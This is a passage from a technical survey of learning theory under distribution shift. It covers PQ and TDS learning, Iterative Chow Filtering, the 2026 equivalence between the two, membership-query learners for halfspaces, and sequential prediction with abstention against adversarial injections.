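In tolerant TDS learning, the learner must accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most a chosen θ. A PQ learner becomes a tolerant TDS learner if it refuses the test set only when its selective classifier abstains on too much of it. For noisy labels, Goel, Shetty and colleagues use the outlier filter itself and limit the error to 2θ + ε plus a constant times λ, where λ is the smallest combined error of any rule in C on the two sources. With high probability, the learner also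 accepts any Q whose density is at most twice that of P everywhere.

For halfspaces through the origin, a PQ learner needs no unlabelled test data. It locates the boundary from the training labels and abstains in a thin region around it, whatever Q is. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the training examples may all have the same label, and the learner must then use the filter to remove test points that are too far out.

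These learners are still far from practical. In ten dimensions, with ε = 1%, only one label in the training set and a filter that controls polynomials of degree 16, the bound in the proof guarantees 1% error only when the boundary is at least 5.6 units from the centre. Only about one training point in 80 million lies beyond such a boundary, so the learner would need about 80 million examples to rule out a nearer one. The filter would also have to control polynomials with 5.3 million coefficients.

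The filter also ignores what the labels imply. In case B, a filter of high enough degree rejects most of (5,10], just as in case A, although every rule that fits the training data gives 0 there.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

For some classes, the sandwiching polynomials these learners need have a very high degree. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) lowered the degree for arbitrary functions of k halfspaces under the Gaussian from exponential in k to about k⁵. It replaces the sharp jump at the boundary with a slope, just outside the boundary for the upper polynomial and just inside it for the lower one, and then approximates the slopes. But for DNF formulas, the best known degree still grew roughly as the square root of the number of terms.

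Squaring the gap causes the difficulty. A gap of 100 on 0.01% of P averages only 0.01, but its square averages 1. In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues called it an open question whether a small average gap was enough for PQ learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved in May that it is, using a method they call Iterative Chow Filtering.

The method first fits a classifier g to the training data by polynomial regression. Like Slice-and-Dice, it then handles the inputs where g outputs 1 separately from those where g outputs 0. In each part, it looks for a polynomial that is small on average on the training points but large on the accepted test points, and rejects the inputs where that polynomial is above a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the rejected inputs are at least R times as common in the test data as in the training data. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains.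 The method is named after Chow parameters, which are averages of a classifier multiplied by products of coordinates.

Requiring these averages to match would be too strict. Suppose P is uniform on [−1,1], Q is uniform on [0,1], and g outputs 1 when x ≥ 0. A classifier that rejects little of P must accept almost all of [0,1], so g outputs 1 on nearly all accepted test points but on only half of P. No filter can make these shares equal. However, Q's density is at most twice P's, so the filter can accept everything with R = 2.

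Writing answers as 0 and 1 shows why the average gap is enough. The classifier wrongly answers 1 where g = 1 and f = 0, so the rate of these errors is the average of g(1 − f), which is at most the average of g(1 − p_down). On accepted test points, the filter keeps the average of g(1 − p_down) to at most about R times its value under P. That value exceeds the average of g(1 − f) under P by at most the average gap between the two polynomials. The same argument with p_up bounds the rate of wrong 0s. The proof never squares anything, so the error rate on Q is at most about R times the rate at which g and f disagree on P.

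The rejected regions together hold at most about 1/R of P, which follows from adding them up as in the 2024 filter. The table compares running times at fixed error and rejection rates, including when the labels contain no noise. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex regions.

| Class | Training distribution | Best earlier PQ learner | Iterative Chow Filtering |
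|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of degree-2 polynomials | uniform | 2^(O(n)) | polynomial |
| Signs of polynomials of fixed degree | Gaussian | 2^(poly(n)) | polynomial |
| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave | none | polynomial |
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform | about n^(√s) | n^(O(log² s)) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform | n^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only | n^((log s)^O(t)) |

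For DNF formulas under the uniform distribution, PQ learning now takes about as long as the best known kind of PAC learning by polynomial regression. The new running time improves on the older one only for very large formulas. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, the old and new exponents both equal 256 at a size of 65,536, and the old one is smaller for most sizes below that. The result matters as evidence that PQ learning under this P is not much harder than PAC learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open whether a fast PQ learner needs sandwiching polynomials.

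### The limit when labels are imperfect

When no rule in C fits both sources exactly, the guarantee depends on λ. Take the rule in C with the smallest combined error, and let λ_train and λ_test be its error rates on the two sources, so that λ = λ_train + λ_test. Let e be the lowest training error of any rule in C, and let r be the permitted rejection rate on P. With R = 1/r, Chandrasekaran and colleagues limit the error rate on Q to

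λ_test + (λ_train + e)/r + ε.

The earlier bound of Goel, Shetty and colleagues was a constant times λ/r, plus ε. The new bound has no unknown constant and does not divide the test error by r. For example, if some rule fits the training data perfectly and errs on 1% of the test data, then with r = 5% the new bound is 1% + ε, and the old one is 20% times a constant, plus ε.

A smaller r means fewer rejections but a higher limit on errors. Since e is at most λ_train, the fraction is at most 2λ_train/r, and this limit equals r when r = √(2λ_train). The limits of 14% and 15% in section 3 come from this choice of r. Halving both the rejections and the fraction would require a rule with a quarter of the training error. The square root matches the lower limit in section 3, so only the constants could improve in general. A user has to choose r without knowing λ_train, because finding the best joint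 rule requires labels from Q.

TDS learning avoids the square root and can reduce the error to a constant times λ. A TDS learner only has to answer when Q is equal or close to P, whereas a PQ learner must keep rejections on P low for every Q. Klivans and colleagues showed that a TDS learner cannot in general do better than a constant times λ.

### Avoiding one kind of error with Gaussian data

The one-sided learners of section 2 are also faster when P is well behaved. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) studies positive reliable learning of halfspaces with Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels. The only earlier method used agnostic learning, which takes about n^(1/ε²) time, and there is strong evidence that agnostic learning cannot be much faster.

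The new running time depends on the bias α of the best halfspace with no false positives, where α is the probability of its less common answer. When α is larger than ε, the running time grows with n as n^(O(log(1/α))). For example, if the best halfspace gives each of its two answers on at least 10% of inputs, the running time is polynomial in n for every ε and grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in 1/ε. The factor that depends on ε can be much larger for very biased halfspaces.

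The gain comes from the 0 labels, which the learner can trust because the best halfspace has no false positives. Every example with label 0 therefore lies on the 0 side of that halfspace, while the 1s may lie on either side. If the learner's current halfspace classifies some examples with label 0 as 1, the learner takes a thin strip of inputs and computes moments of the 0s in it. These moments narrow the possible corrections down to a few directions, and the learner picks one at random. It usually cannot tell whether a step helped, because very different halfspaces can have almost the same error rate, so it repeats the whole random walk many times. This makes it very likely that at least one run comes close to the best halfspace.

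Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need n^(Ω(log(1/α))) time when ε is below α/2. This large family of methods therefore cannot avoid the logarithm in the exponent.

A fast one-sided learner for Gaussian inputs does not necessarily give a fast PQ learner (see section 4). For intersections of k halfspaces, *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* gives a negative reliable learner whose time grows with n as n^(O(log(k/ε))). The learner works even if the inputs are not exactly Gaussian, as long as events that are rare under the Gaussian stay rare. But for PQ learning and TDS learning with Gaussian training data, statistical query algorithms need n^(Ω(1/ε²)) time for intersections of just two halfspaces, even with noise-free labels. At ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, the exponent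 is about 5 for the reliable learner and 10,000 for PQ and TDS learning. The fast learner avoids only false negatives, so PQ learning and getting both one-sided learners could still be equally hard under the Gaussian.

### Guarantees for single predictions

The learners described so far limit the share of wrong answers but do not guarantee that any particular answer is right. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) return to Rivest and Sloan's requirement that every answer be correct, and allow an adversary to move test points. For each test point, their learner either abstains or gives a prediction and a radius. The prediction is correct if the target is in C and the adversary moved the point by less than the radius.

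In case B of the interval example, all rules that fit the data agree except in the two small gaps around 2 and 3. At 2.5 the learner answers 1 with radius 0.48. The nearer gap starts at 2.98, so an original point less than 0.48 away must also have label 1. At 3 the learner abstains. If the correct answer is the label of the moved point rather than the original point, the radius is unlimited wherever the fitting rules agree. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can give a larger radius anywhere.

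Since the guarantee applies to each point separately, a shift from P to Q affects only how often the learner answers. Balcan and colleagues measure this effect with a number Θ. For each s above ε, they consider all rules in C that differ from f on at most a share s of P, find the share of Q on which some of these rules disagree, and divide that share of Q by s. Θ is the highest value of this ratio. With on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² training examples, where d is the VC dimension, the learner answers on at least a share 1 − Θε − δ of Q on average.

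The two cases in section 1 have the same P and Q but very different values of Θ. In case B, rules that differ from f on less than 20% of P are intervals with slightly different ends, and they disagree on at most a share 2s of Q. When the limit is just above 20%, the always-0 rule and small intervals anywhere on the line also qualify, so Θ is 1/0.2 = 5. With ε and δ at 1%, the learner answers on at least 94% of Q. In case A, the always-0 rule and tiny intervals qualify for every s, so Θ is 1/ε and the theorem doesn't guarantee any answers.

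This learner works for any P and needs no unlabelled test data, but like the 1988 model it may abstain on almost everything, including points from P. Balcan and colleagues show that it avoids this for halfspaces through the origin when the inputs have a log-concave distribution with variance 1 in every direction. If an adversary can move each point by up to 0.05, the learner can still guarantee the correct label of the moved point for at least 90% of original points, minus a term that shrinks with more training data.

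Finding the radius for a halfspace means searching for two halfspaces that fit the training data and for the nearest point where they disagree. General-purpose optimization software can attempt this, but Balcan and colleagues left open how to do it efficiently for neural networks. If no rule fits the training data exactly, their learner keeps every rule with training error up to a chosen limit and answers only where all of these rules agree. Its answers are certain to match the best rule in C, which may itself be wrong.

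## 2026, refusing a whole test set is as hard as refusing single points

One can turn any PQ learner into a TDS learner (see section 7), so TDS learning is no harder than PQ learning. It looks much easier, because a TDS learner may refuse the whole test set as soon as Q differs from P, while a PQ learner has to decide about each input separately. But before 2026 nobody knew whether it was easier. For halfspaces, nobody had ruled out a fast TDS learner that works for every P.

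In May 2026 Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning and PQ learning take the same computing time, up to polynomial factors, when the learner has to work for every P. Their method builds a PQ learner for any class C from a TDS learner for C. It starts by running the TDS learner on samples from P and Q. A refusal is the difficult case, but if the TDS learner reliably accepts, its classifier has low error on Q and the PQ learner can use it without abstaining.

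### From a refusal to a test for single points

A TDS learner must nearly always accept when the test points come from P, so if it often refuses sets of m points from Q, its decision gives some evidence of whether a set of m points came from P or Q. But a PQ learner needs a test that works on a single point.

Klivans and colleagues use a hybrid argument to build an algorithm that weakly distinguishes points from P and Q. They start with m test points from P and replace them one at a time with points from Q. The probability that the TDS learner accepts falls from its value for P to its value for Q, so at least one replacement must account for at least 1/m of the fall. The algorithm fixes the other m − 1 points at that step, puts an unknown point x in the remaining place, and runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, x is slightly more likely to have come from P.

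The proof assumes that the learner refuses with probability at most 1% when P and Q are equal, and at least 2% on the actual data. It follows that, for some labelled training sample, the two acceptance probabilities differ by at least 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test points, replacing some single point must lower the acceptance probability by at least 0.0003 percentage points. Many choices of the other 999 points give no useful test, so the algorithm draws them repeatedly and measures each resulting test on new samples. It finds a test whose acceptance probabilities under P and Q differ by an amount of order 1/m. Similar arguments appear in *On Learning vs. Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017), which connects learning with telling structured labels from random ones.

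The test can perform far better than this guarantee. In case A of the interval example, half of Q lies above 5, where P has no points. Suppose the TDS learner takes 1,000 test points and refuses if more than ten lie above 5. One point can change the decision only if exactly ten of the others lie above 5. After 20 replacements, this happens with probability 17.6%. The next replacement is above 5 half the time, so it lowers the acceptance probability by 8.8 percentage points. Once the algorithm has fixed 999 points with exactly ten above 5, the learner accepts if x is at most 5 and refuses otherwise.

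### Why ordinary boosting fails

AdaBoost, the algorithm from section 6, could be used to strengthen the weak test. It gives more weight to the points that earlier tests got wrong, which changes P and Q into new distributions P′ and Q′. Running the TDS learner on P′ and Q′ then produces the next weak test.

This works only while the learner keeps refusing. If it accepts P′ and Q′, it returns a classifier with low error on Q′ and no new test, so AdaBoost cannot continue. The classifier may also be useless on Q. For example, if Q′ gives probability 1% to a set of inputs that makes up half of Q, a classifier with 1% error on Q′ could be wrong on that entire half.

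Klivans and colleagues avoid this by dividing the inputs into regions and restricting P and Q to each region. Within a region, the test points keep their original proportions. If the TDS learner accepts there, its classifier has low error on Q in that region, so the algorithm can keep that classifier and continue elsewhere.

### Sorting inputs with a branching program

Klivans and colleagues create the regions by adapting martingale boosting, which Long and Servedio introduced in 2005. The method uses a branching program, here a triangular grid of nodes with T levels. Every input starts at the top node. At each level, a weak test moves it right if it looks more like a point from P, and left if it looks more like a point from Q. Going left and then right leads to the same node as going right and then left, so the program has only T(T + 1)/2 nodes, while a tree with separate branches would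 have about 2^T.

The algorithm treats each node as follows.

1. Estimate what share of P and what share of Q reaches the node. If almost none of P does, abstain there. If almost none of Q does, answer there with any label.
2. Otherwise, run the TDS learner on points from P and Q that reach the node. If it accepts at least about 95% of the time, run it several times and answer with the majority vote of the classifiers it returns.
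3. Otherwise, turn its refusals into a weak test and use that test to send inputs to the next level.

At the last level, the classifier abstains at nodes in the left half of the grid and answers in the right half.

A weak test might send nearly all points from both sources the same way, so the algorithm balances each test by randomly changing some of its outputs so that half of an equal blend of points from P and Q goes each way. A point from P then moves right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, and a point from Q with probability at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is of order 1/m. After T levels, the two groups have drifted about γT steps from the middle in opposite directions, while chance has spread each group by about √T steps. The drift exceeds the spread once T is well above 1/γ², so T grows as m². With γ = 1%, 23,026 levels are enough to leave at most 1% of P in the left half and at most 1%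 of Q in the right half.

Case A needs far fewer levels because the test "is x at most 5?" is so good. At the top node, 75% of an equal blend passes it. To balance the test, the algorithm sends a passing point right with probability 2/3 and left otherwise. Points above 5 always go left. Both sources are therefore uniform on [0,5] among the points that go right, so the TDS learner accepts and returns the always-0 rule. The algorithm then repeats this on the points that went left.

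| Tests so far | Share of P still on the left | Share of Q still on the left | Ratio of P to Q there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.39% | 50.2% | 0.78% |

If the classifier abstains on inputs that go left in all three tests, it rejects everything above 5 and only 0.39% of P. It correctly answers 0 on all other inputs. The rejected points from P are a random selection, since every input up to 5 has the same chance of going left three times.

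In case B, where f is 1 only on [2,3], the same TDS learner would again refuse, and the classifier would needlessly reject (5,10]. A less conservative TDS learner could accept the whole test set, because the training labels determine f above 5. So how often the PQ learner abstains on Q depends on which TDS learner it uses.

### Counting rejections region by region

The main idea of the proof is easiest to follow with exact probabilities. Write P(R) and Q(R) for the probabilities that the two sources give to a region R. The branching program divides the inputs into regions of three kinds:

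- In an accepted region, the TDS learner has returned a classifier with error at most ε on the part of Q that lies there.
- In a mostly-Q region, P(R) ≤ ε·Q(R). The classifier abstains.
- In a mostly-P region, Q(R) ≤ ε·P(R). The classifier answers 1, whether or not that is right.

The classifier rejects only mostly-Q regions, so its rejection rate on P is

Σ P(R) ≤ ε · Σ Q(R) ≤ ε,

where both sums run over the mostly-Q regions. The last step holds because the regions do not overlap, so their probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. By the same argument, mostly-P regions contain at most a share ε of Q. The errors in accepted regions also add up to at most ε, since each region counts in proportion to its share of Q. The error rate on Q is therefore at most 2ε.

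These limits do not depend on the number of regions. Slice-and-Dice gives each of its M rounds an equal part of a fixed budget, so every call must be more accurate when M is larger. Here, the rejections a region may cause depend on how many test points it contains. With ε = 5%, a mostly-Q region with 40% of Q may contain up to 2% of P, and one with 0.1% of Q may contain up to 0.005%. The total is at most 5% of P, however many regions there are. The outlier filter in section 7 relies on the same sum.

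The number of regions matters again once the algorithm has to estimate the probabilities, because small errors in the estimates of P(R) can add up over all the regions. For very small regions, the error can also be larger than P(R) itself, so the algorithm cannot check the ratio.

The formal proof therefore goes back to a fixed limit on how much rarely visited nodes may add to the rejection rate. The algorithm estimates the share of P at each node to within ε/(4T(T + 1)) and abstains if the estimate is below three times that amount. A node where it abstains for this reason contains at most ε/(T(T + 1)) of P. There are T(T + 1)/2 nodes, so together these nodes add at most ε/2 to the rejection rate. With ε = 1% and T = 23,026 levels, the program has 265 million nodes, and each rarely visited node may contain at most about 2 × 10^(−11) of P.

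The last level adds at most ε to the rejection rate, bringing the total to at most 1.5ε. On Q, rarely visited nodes add at most ε/2 to the error rate and the last level adds at most ε. Accepted nodes add at most 4ε, because the majority vote can be less accurate than a single run. The total error rate is therefore at most 5.5ε, so a user who wants both rates below 5% can set ε to 0.9%.

Dividing the allowed estimation error among the nodes requires many more examples than dividing the allowed failure probability, which adds only a logarithmic factor. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating to within ε/(4T(T + 1)) takes on the order of T⁴/ε² examples. Since T grows as m², this number grows as m⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors.

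The finished classifier is slow as well. It contains the TDS learner's code and may run it once per level to classify a single new input. With the constants in the proof, even a TDS learner that needs only 100 test points could require hundreds of billions of levels. The number of levels and the running time are still polynomial, which is enough for the reduction's main use, showing that TDS learning is hard. The classifier also makes random choices, so it can answer an input on one run and abstain on the same input on the next.

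### Hardness without assumptions on P

Together with the 2021 equivalence, the reduction shows that TDS learning, PQ learning and reliable learning of a class take the same time, up to polynomial factors, when P is arbitrary. It follows that parities have a fast TDS learner, and that a fast TDS learner for conjunctions would give a fast PAC learner for DNF formulas.

For halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues conclude that TDS learning to accuracy ε is at least as hard as PAC learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces, up to a constant factor. The argument is the one for DNF formulas in section 6 with 0 and 1 exchanged. In an intersection of k halfspaces, none of the halfspaces has false negatives, and at least one correctly outputs 0 on at least 1/k of the inputs outside the intersection. A negative reliable learner must do nearly as well, and boosting then produces a PAC learner for the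 intersection.

Tiegel (2026) points out in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that no known polynomial-time algorithm learns intersections of even two halfspaces. In March 2026, *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, by Alman, Patel and Servedio, gave the first algorithm for two halfspaces whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm learns any function of k halfspaces in time 2^(√n·(log n)^O(k)).

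There is also cryptographic evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for intersections of many halfspaces, some of it based on the difficulty of lattice problems. ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) that Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 lowered the company's confidence in structured lattices but raised it in unstructured ones. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from OpenAI's October release, lists 40 topics in theoretical computer science, none with a title about learning DNF formulas or intersections of halfspaces.

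Requiring a margin, meaning that no input lies too close to the boundary, does not avoid the problem, because conjunctions are halfspaces with a margin. The margin of an input is its distance from the boundary after rescaling it to length 1. For example, if "present" is +1 and "absent" is −1, a conjunction that requires all of 100 attributes outputs 1 exactly when their sum exceeds 99. The sum is 100 if all are present and at most 98 otherwise, which gives a margin of at least 1/1,000. The margin shrinks only polynomially as the number of attributes grows, so a fast TDS learner for halfspaces with margins of this size would again learn DNF formulas.

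Even with a margin, the best running times for learning intersections of halfspaces are far from polynomial. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives an algorithm for k halfspaces with margin ρ whose running time is exponential in √(n·log(1/ρ)·log k). The general problem is NP-hard even for two halfspaces if the learner must return an intersection of halfspaces.

Unless these problems turn out to be easy, fast TDS learners for halfspaces need assumptions about P, like those in section 7. Klivans and colleagues left open whether TDS and PQ learning are also equally hard when P is a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. Their proof runs the TDS learner on the part of P that reaches a node, and part of a Gaussian is generally not Gaussian. A property that holds for each input individually, such as a margin, still holds on that part.

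They mention constant-depth circuits under the uniform distribution as a possible gap, because these had an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Iterative Chow Filtering has since provided a much faster PQ learner for such circuits, so they are no longer good evidence of a gap.

### When no rule fits both sources

The reduction also has an agnostic version. As in section 7, λ = λ_train + λ_test is the smallest combined error of any rule in C on the two sources. Suppose the TDS learner guarantees an error rate of at most A·λ + ε whenever it accepts, for some constant A. The user chooses η, which sets the permitted rejection rate on P.

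The algorithm now applies the ratio rule directly. It abstains at every node where the estimated share of P is at most η times the estimated share of Q. By the same sum as before, these nodes add about η to the rejection rate. At all other nodes, Q is less than 1/η times as common as P. The best joint rule's training errors can therefore count up to 1/η times as much as they do under P, and its test errors count once. Adding up the TDS learner's guarantees over the accepted nodes limits their contribution to the error rate on Q to

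A·(λ_test + λ_train/η),

plus a constant times ε. Klivans and colleagues state the weaker limit A·λ/η, because the last lines of their proof exchange the weights of the two sources. With A = 2, η = 10% and an error of 0.5% on each source, the two limits are 11% and 20%.

In general, no PQ learner can achieve an error below order λ/η while rejecting at most a fraction η of P, even with unlimited data and computing time. The two tasks therefore differ when labels are noisy, because a TDS learner can reach an error of order λ.

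Rejectron can also handle imperfect labels, but it needs an oracle that returns the best rule in C. The TDS learner in this reduction may be worse than the best rule by a constant factor and may return a classifier outside C.

### Asking for the labels of chosen points

Membership queries also avoid the hardness of halfspaces, for every P and Q. Klivans and colleagues let the learner request the label of any point it chooses, but only before it receives any test data. They prove that halfspaces in n dimensions then have a PQ learner whose running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

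First, the algorithm makes the boundary pass through the origin by adding a coordinate that is always 1. The target then outputs 1 where w·x ≥ 0 for some unknown direction w of length 1. To estimate w, the algorithm queries random points from a Gaussian distribution, writes the labels as +1 and −1, multiplies each point by its label, and takes the average. The Gaussian is symmetric around w, so the components perpendicular to w cancel, and the average has the same direction as w.

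The classifier then uses a margin rule, answering an input x only when |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. If every input is rescaled to length 1 and the estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w, then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3. The sign of ŵ·x is therefore right whenever the classifier answers, and the classifier answers every input with margin γ or more.

This doesn't help if nearly all training points lie close to the boundary. The algorithm therefore starts with a Forster transform, a linear map followed by rescaling all points to length 1, which spreads the points about evenly over all directions. For example, the four points (±0.01, ±1) have margins of only about 0.01 from a vertical boundary through the origin. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of 100 and rescaling raises the margins to about 0.71. A linear map keeps the boundary flat, so the transformed data still fit a halfspace.

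After the transform, the average of (w·x)² over the points is at least 1/(2n) for every direction w. No single value exceeds 1, so at least a fraction 1/(4n) of the points have a margin of at least 1/(2√n). The algorithm learns to classify these points, removes them, and repeats on the rest. If too many points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, no such transform exists, and the algorithm works within that subspace instead. Each round still removes at least a fraction 1/(4n) of the remaining points.

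After 4n·ln(2/ε) rounds, at most a fraction ε/2 of the training points remain. A new input passes through the rounds in order and gets its label from the first round whose margin rule accepts it. If no round accepts it, the classifier abstains. For n = 10, ε = 2% and δ = 5%, the proof allows up to 185 rounds with about ten million queries each. It uses the union bound to divide the failure probability among the rounds.

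With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer this classifier gives is correct, and the learner needs no unlabelled test points. The method therefore achieves Rivest and Sloan's 1988 goal, apart from the small chance of failure. Hopkins and colleagues had proved an exponential lower bound for learning halfspaces in this sense with queries, but their bound doesn't cover the new algorithm because it applies only to queries inside a ball of limited radius, and the algorithm may query points at any distance.

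Queries do not always help. In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) studied learners that must either return a nearly optimal classifier or report that the data violate an assumption, with no shift between training and test data. They proved that queries cannot make such a learner faster than ordinary learning from samples under the same assumption. Labels in their setting can be arbitrary, so the label at one point may give no information about the label at another. In the halfspace result, a single halfspace determines every label, so each one narrows down the boundary.

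The algorithm depends on this, because most of its queries are at random points that may not resemble anything in P or Q. If the inputs are images, for example, a person might have to label pure noise, and the same halfspace would have to label that noise correctly too.

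## 2023 to 2026, abstention in sequences and in imitation

Rejectron and many later learners examine a batch of test points before choosing where to abstain. A spam filter, however, often has to respond to each message before the next one arrives. It may receive the correct label afterwards and use it on later messages. In this setting, researchers replace the two rates with two counts over a sequence of T inputs. They count mistakes, and they count abstentions on genuine inputs, which are those drawn from P. An adversary may insert other inputs, and abstentions on these are not counted.

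### Trading mistakes for "don't know" answers

In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied the case in which an adversary chooses every input. The class C is finite, some rule in it fits all the labels, and the learner sees the correct label after each response. A learner that may never err can answer only where all the rules that fit the labels so far agree, as Rivest and Sloan's classifier does. Each abstention then eliminates at least one rule, so the learner abstains at most |C| − 1 times. A learner that never abstains can give the majority answer of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂|C| mistakes.

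Allowing a single mistake already saves most of the abstentions. The learner counts how many remaining rules give each answer. If the smaller group has at least √|C| rules, the learner abstains, and otherwise it gives the majority answer. Each abstention eliminates at least √|C| rules, so at most √|C| abstentions come before the first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than √|C| rules, and the learner that never errs can finish from there with fewer than √|C| further abstentions. With k mistakes allowed, the same idea needs at most

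(k + 1)·|C|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. For the 5,052 interval rules in section 1, the limit falls from 5,051 abstentions with no mistakes to 142 with one and 51 with two. With 12 mistakes, the learner never has to abstain.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only two eggs. A mistake corresponds to breaking the first egg, after which the search must go one floor at a time. Adjusting the threshold after each input, as in the best solution to the puzzle, lowers the limit for one mistake from 2√|C| to about √(2|C|), or 100 in the example.

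These limits are useless for infinite classes. Suppose each rule labels points on a line 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. The adversary can place every input between the highest 0 and the lowest 1 seen so far. A learner that never errs must then abstain every time, and a deterministic learner that always answers can be wrong every time.

### Inserting inputs into a genuine sequence

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by penalizing abstentions only on genuine inputs. The adversary first fixes P and a target f in C. Each of the T rounds then proceeds as follows.

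1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input of its choice. If it does not, a fresh input comes from P.
2. The learner sees the input, but not its origin, and answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label f(x).

The adversary may insert any number of inputs but cannot falsify a label. Before it sees the genuine input, it must decide whether to insert one of its own. Unlike in PQ learning, the learner has no training sample known to be genuine, because the inserted inputs are mixed into all the data it has received.

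For the cut-off rules, the learner can now do well by answering only where all remaining rules agree. It never errs, and it abstains on the newest of n genuine inputs only if that input is one of the two closest to the cut-off, one on each side. Each genuine input is equally likely to come last, so this has probability at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to at most 20 abstentions on average. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap in which the learner abstains.

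For intervals, the same rule abstains on almost everything until the learner sees a 1. A better learner answers whenever the nearest earlier inputs on both sides have the same label. In case A, where P covers [0,5] and f is 1 only on [7,8], the adversary can insert 6 and 9 and then 7.5. The learner wrongly answers 0 at 7.5, but the true label then locates the interval, so the learner cannot make another mistake. The number of genuine abstentions grows only as log T.

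### An algorithm for when P is known

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues extend this to every class of finite VC dimension d if the learner knows P. Let V be the set of rules that fit all labels so far. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the rules in V can label k random points from P in every possible way, so that ρ₁(V) is the probability that they disagree on one random point. The algorithm works as follows.

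1. Start with V = C and k = d.
2. When an input x arrives, split V into the rules that output 0 at x and those that output 1. Compute ρ_k for each part.
3. If both values are at least 60% of ρ_k(V), abstain. Otherwise give the answer of the part with the larger value.
4. After seeing the label, keep only the part that was right.
5. If ρ_k(V) is now at most T^(−k), lower k by 1.
6. Once k reaches 0, the remaining rules disagree on at most a share 1/T of P. From then on, answer only where they all agree.

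For intervals, d is 2 and ρ₂(C) is 1. Suppose the first input in case A is 1. The rules that output 0 there can label two random points from P in every way only if both points lie on the same side of 1, which has probability 68%. The rules that output 1 there can do so only if the points lie on opposite sides, which has probability 32%. The learner therefore correctly answers 0.

If the adversary later inserts 7.5, the rules that output 1 there have ρ₂ = 0, because an interval that covers 7.5 and one point of [0,5] also covers every point between them. The learner wrongly predicts 0, and this mistake reduces ρ₂(V) to 0, so k drops to 1. The only points from P that remain uncertain are those above the highest point in [0,5] seen with label 0.

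In general, a mistake leaves the part of V with the smaller value, which is below 60% of ρ_k(V). At level k, ρ_k(V) starts at 1 or less and the level ends when it reaches T^(−k), so the learner makes about 2k·ln T mistakes there. The total over all levels is of order d²·log T.

The limit on abstentions rests on a fact about sets of points. If both parts can label k points in every way, then V can label those k points together with x in every way. When the learner abstains, the two parts' values add up to at least 120% of ρ_k(V), so they must overlap on at least 20% of it. For a random x from P, the average probability of such an overlap is ρ_(k+1)(V). This is at most T^(−(k+1)), because the algorithm has already finished level k + 1. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a genuine input with probability at most

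5·ρ_(k+1)(V)/ρ_k(V) ≤ 5/T.

This averages at most five abstentions per level, and Goel, Hanneke and colleagues bound the total by 6d. Inserted inputs only shrink V, so the learner never has to judge which inputs are genuine. The guarantee also holds if the learner sees labels only when it answers.

Knowing P is a strong assumption, because the algorithm compares probabilities as small as T^(−d). The number of samples needed to estimate these directly would grow as a power of T, with an exponent of order d.

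### The price of not knowing P

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues also found learners that do not need to know P, but only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. Both counts grew roughly as √T, far faster than log T. In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this gap is unavoidable, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each rule outputs 1 along one path from the root and 0 everywhere else. With T = 10,000, the rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100. The adversary picks a path at random. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 100 children of the next node on the path. Only one of those children is on the path. The inputs in one random block are genuine draws from P, which is uniform over the children of that block's node, and the adversary inserts the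 inputs in all the other blocks.

The learner cannot tell which block is genuine. Until the child with label 1 appears, answering 0 on a new child is wrong with probability at least 1/100. Abstaining incurs a penalty of 1/100 on average, because the block is genuine with that probability. A constant share of the rounds are like this, so errors and abstention penalties add up to a total of order 100, which is √T. A learner that knew P would recognize the genuine block, abstain in the other 99 without penalty, and err at most once.

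Edelman and Goel also found new learners that work without P. Their learner answers only when a mistake would resolve much of the uncertainty about earlier inputs. For halfspaces in the plane, the sum of mistakes and genuine abstentions grows roughly as T^(2/3). The proof compares two earlier points by which lies farther towards the positive side. In any large enough set of labelled points, such a comparison and the labels of the other points determine the label of some further point. Edelman and Goel left halfspaces in three or more dimensions open.

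### AbstainBoost

Also in February 2026, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown. The guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its insertions in advance.

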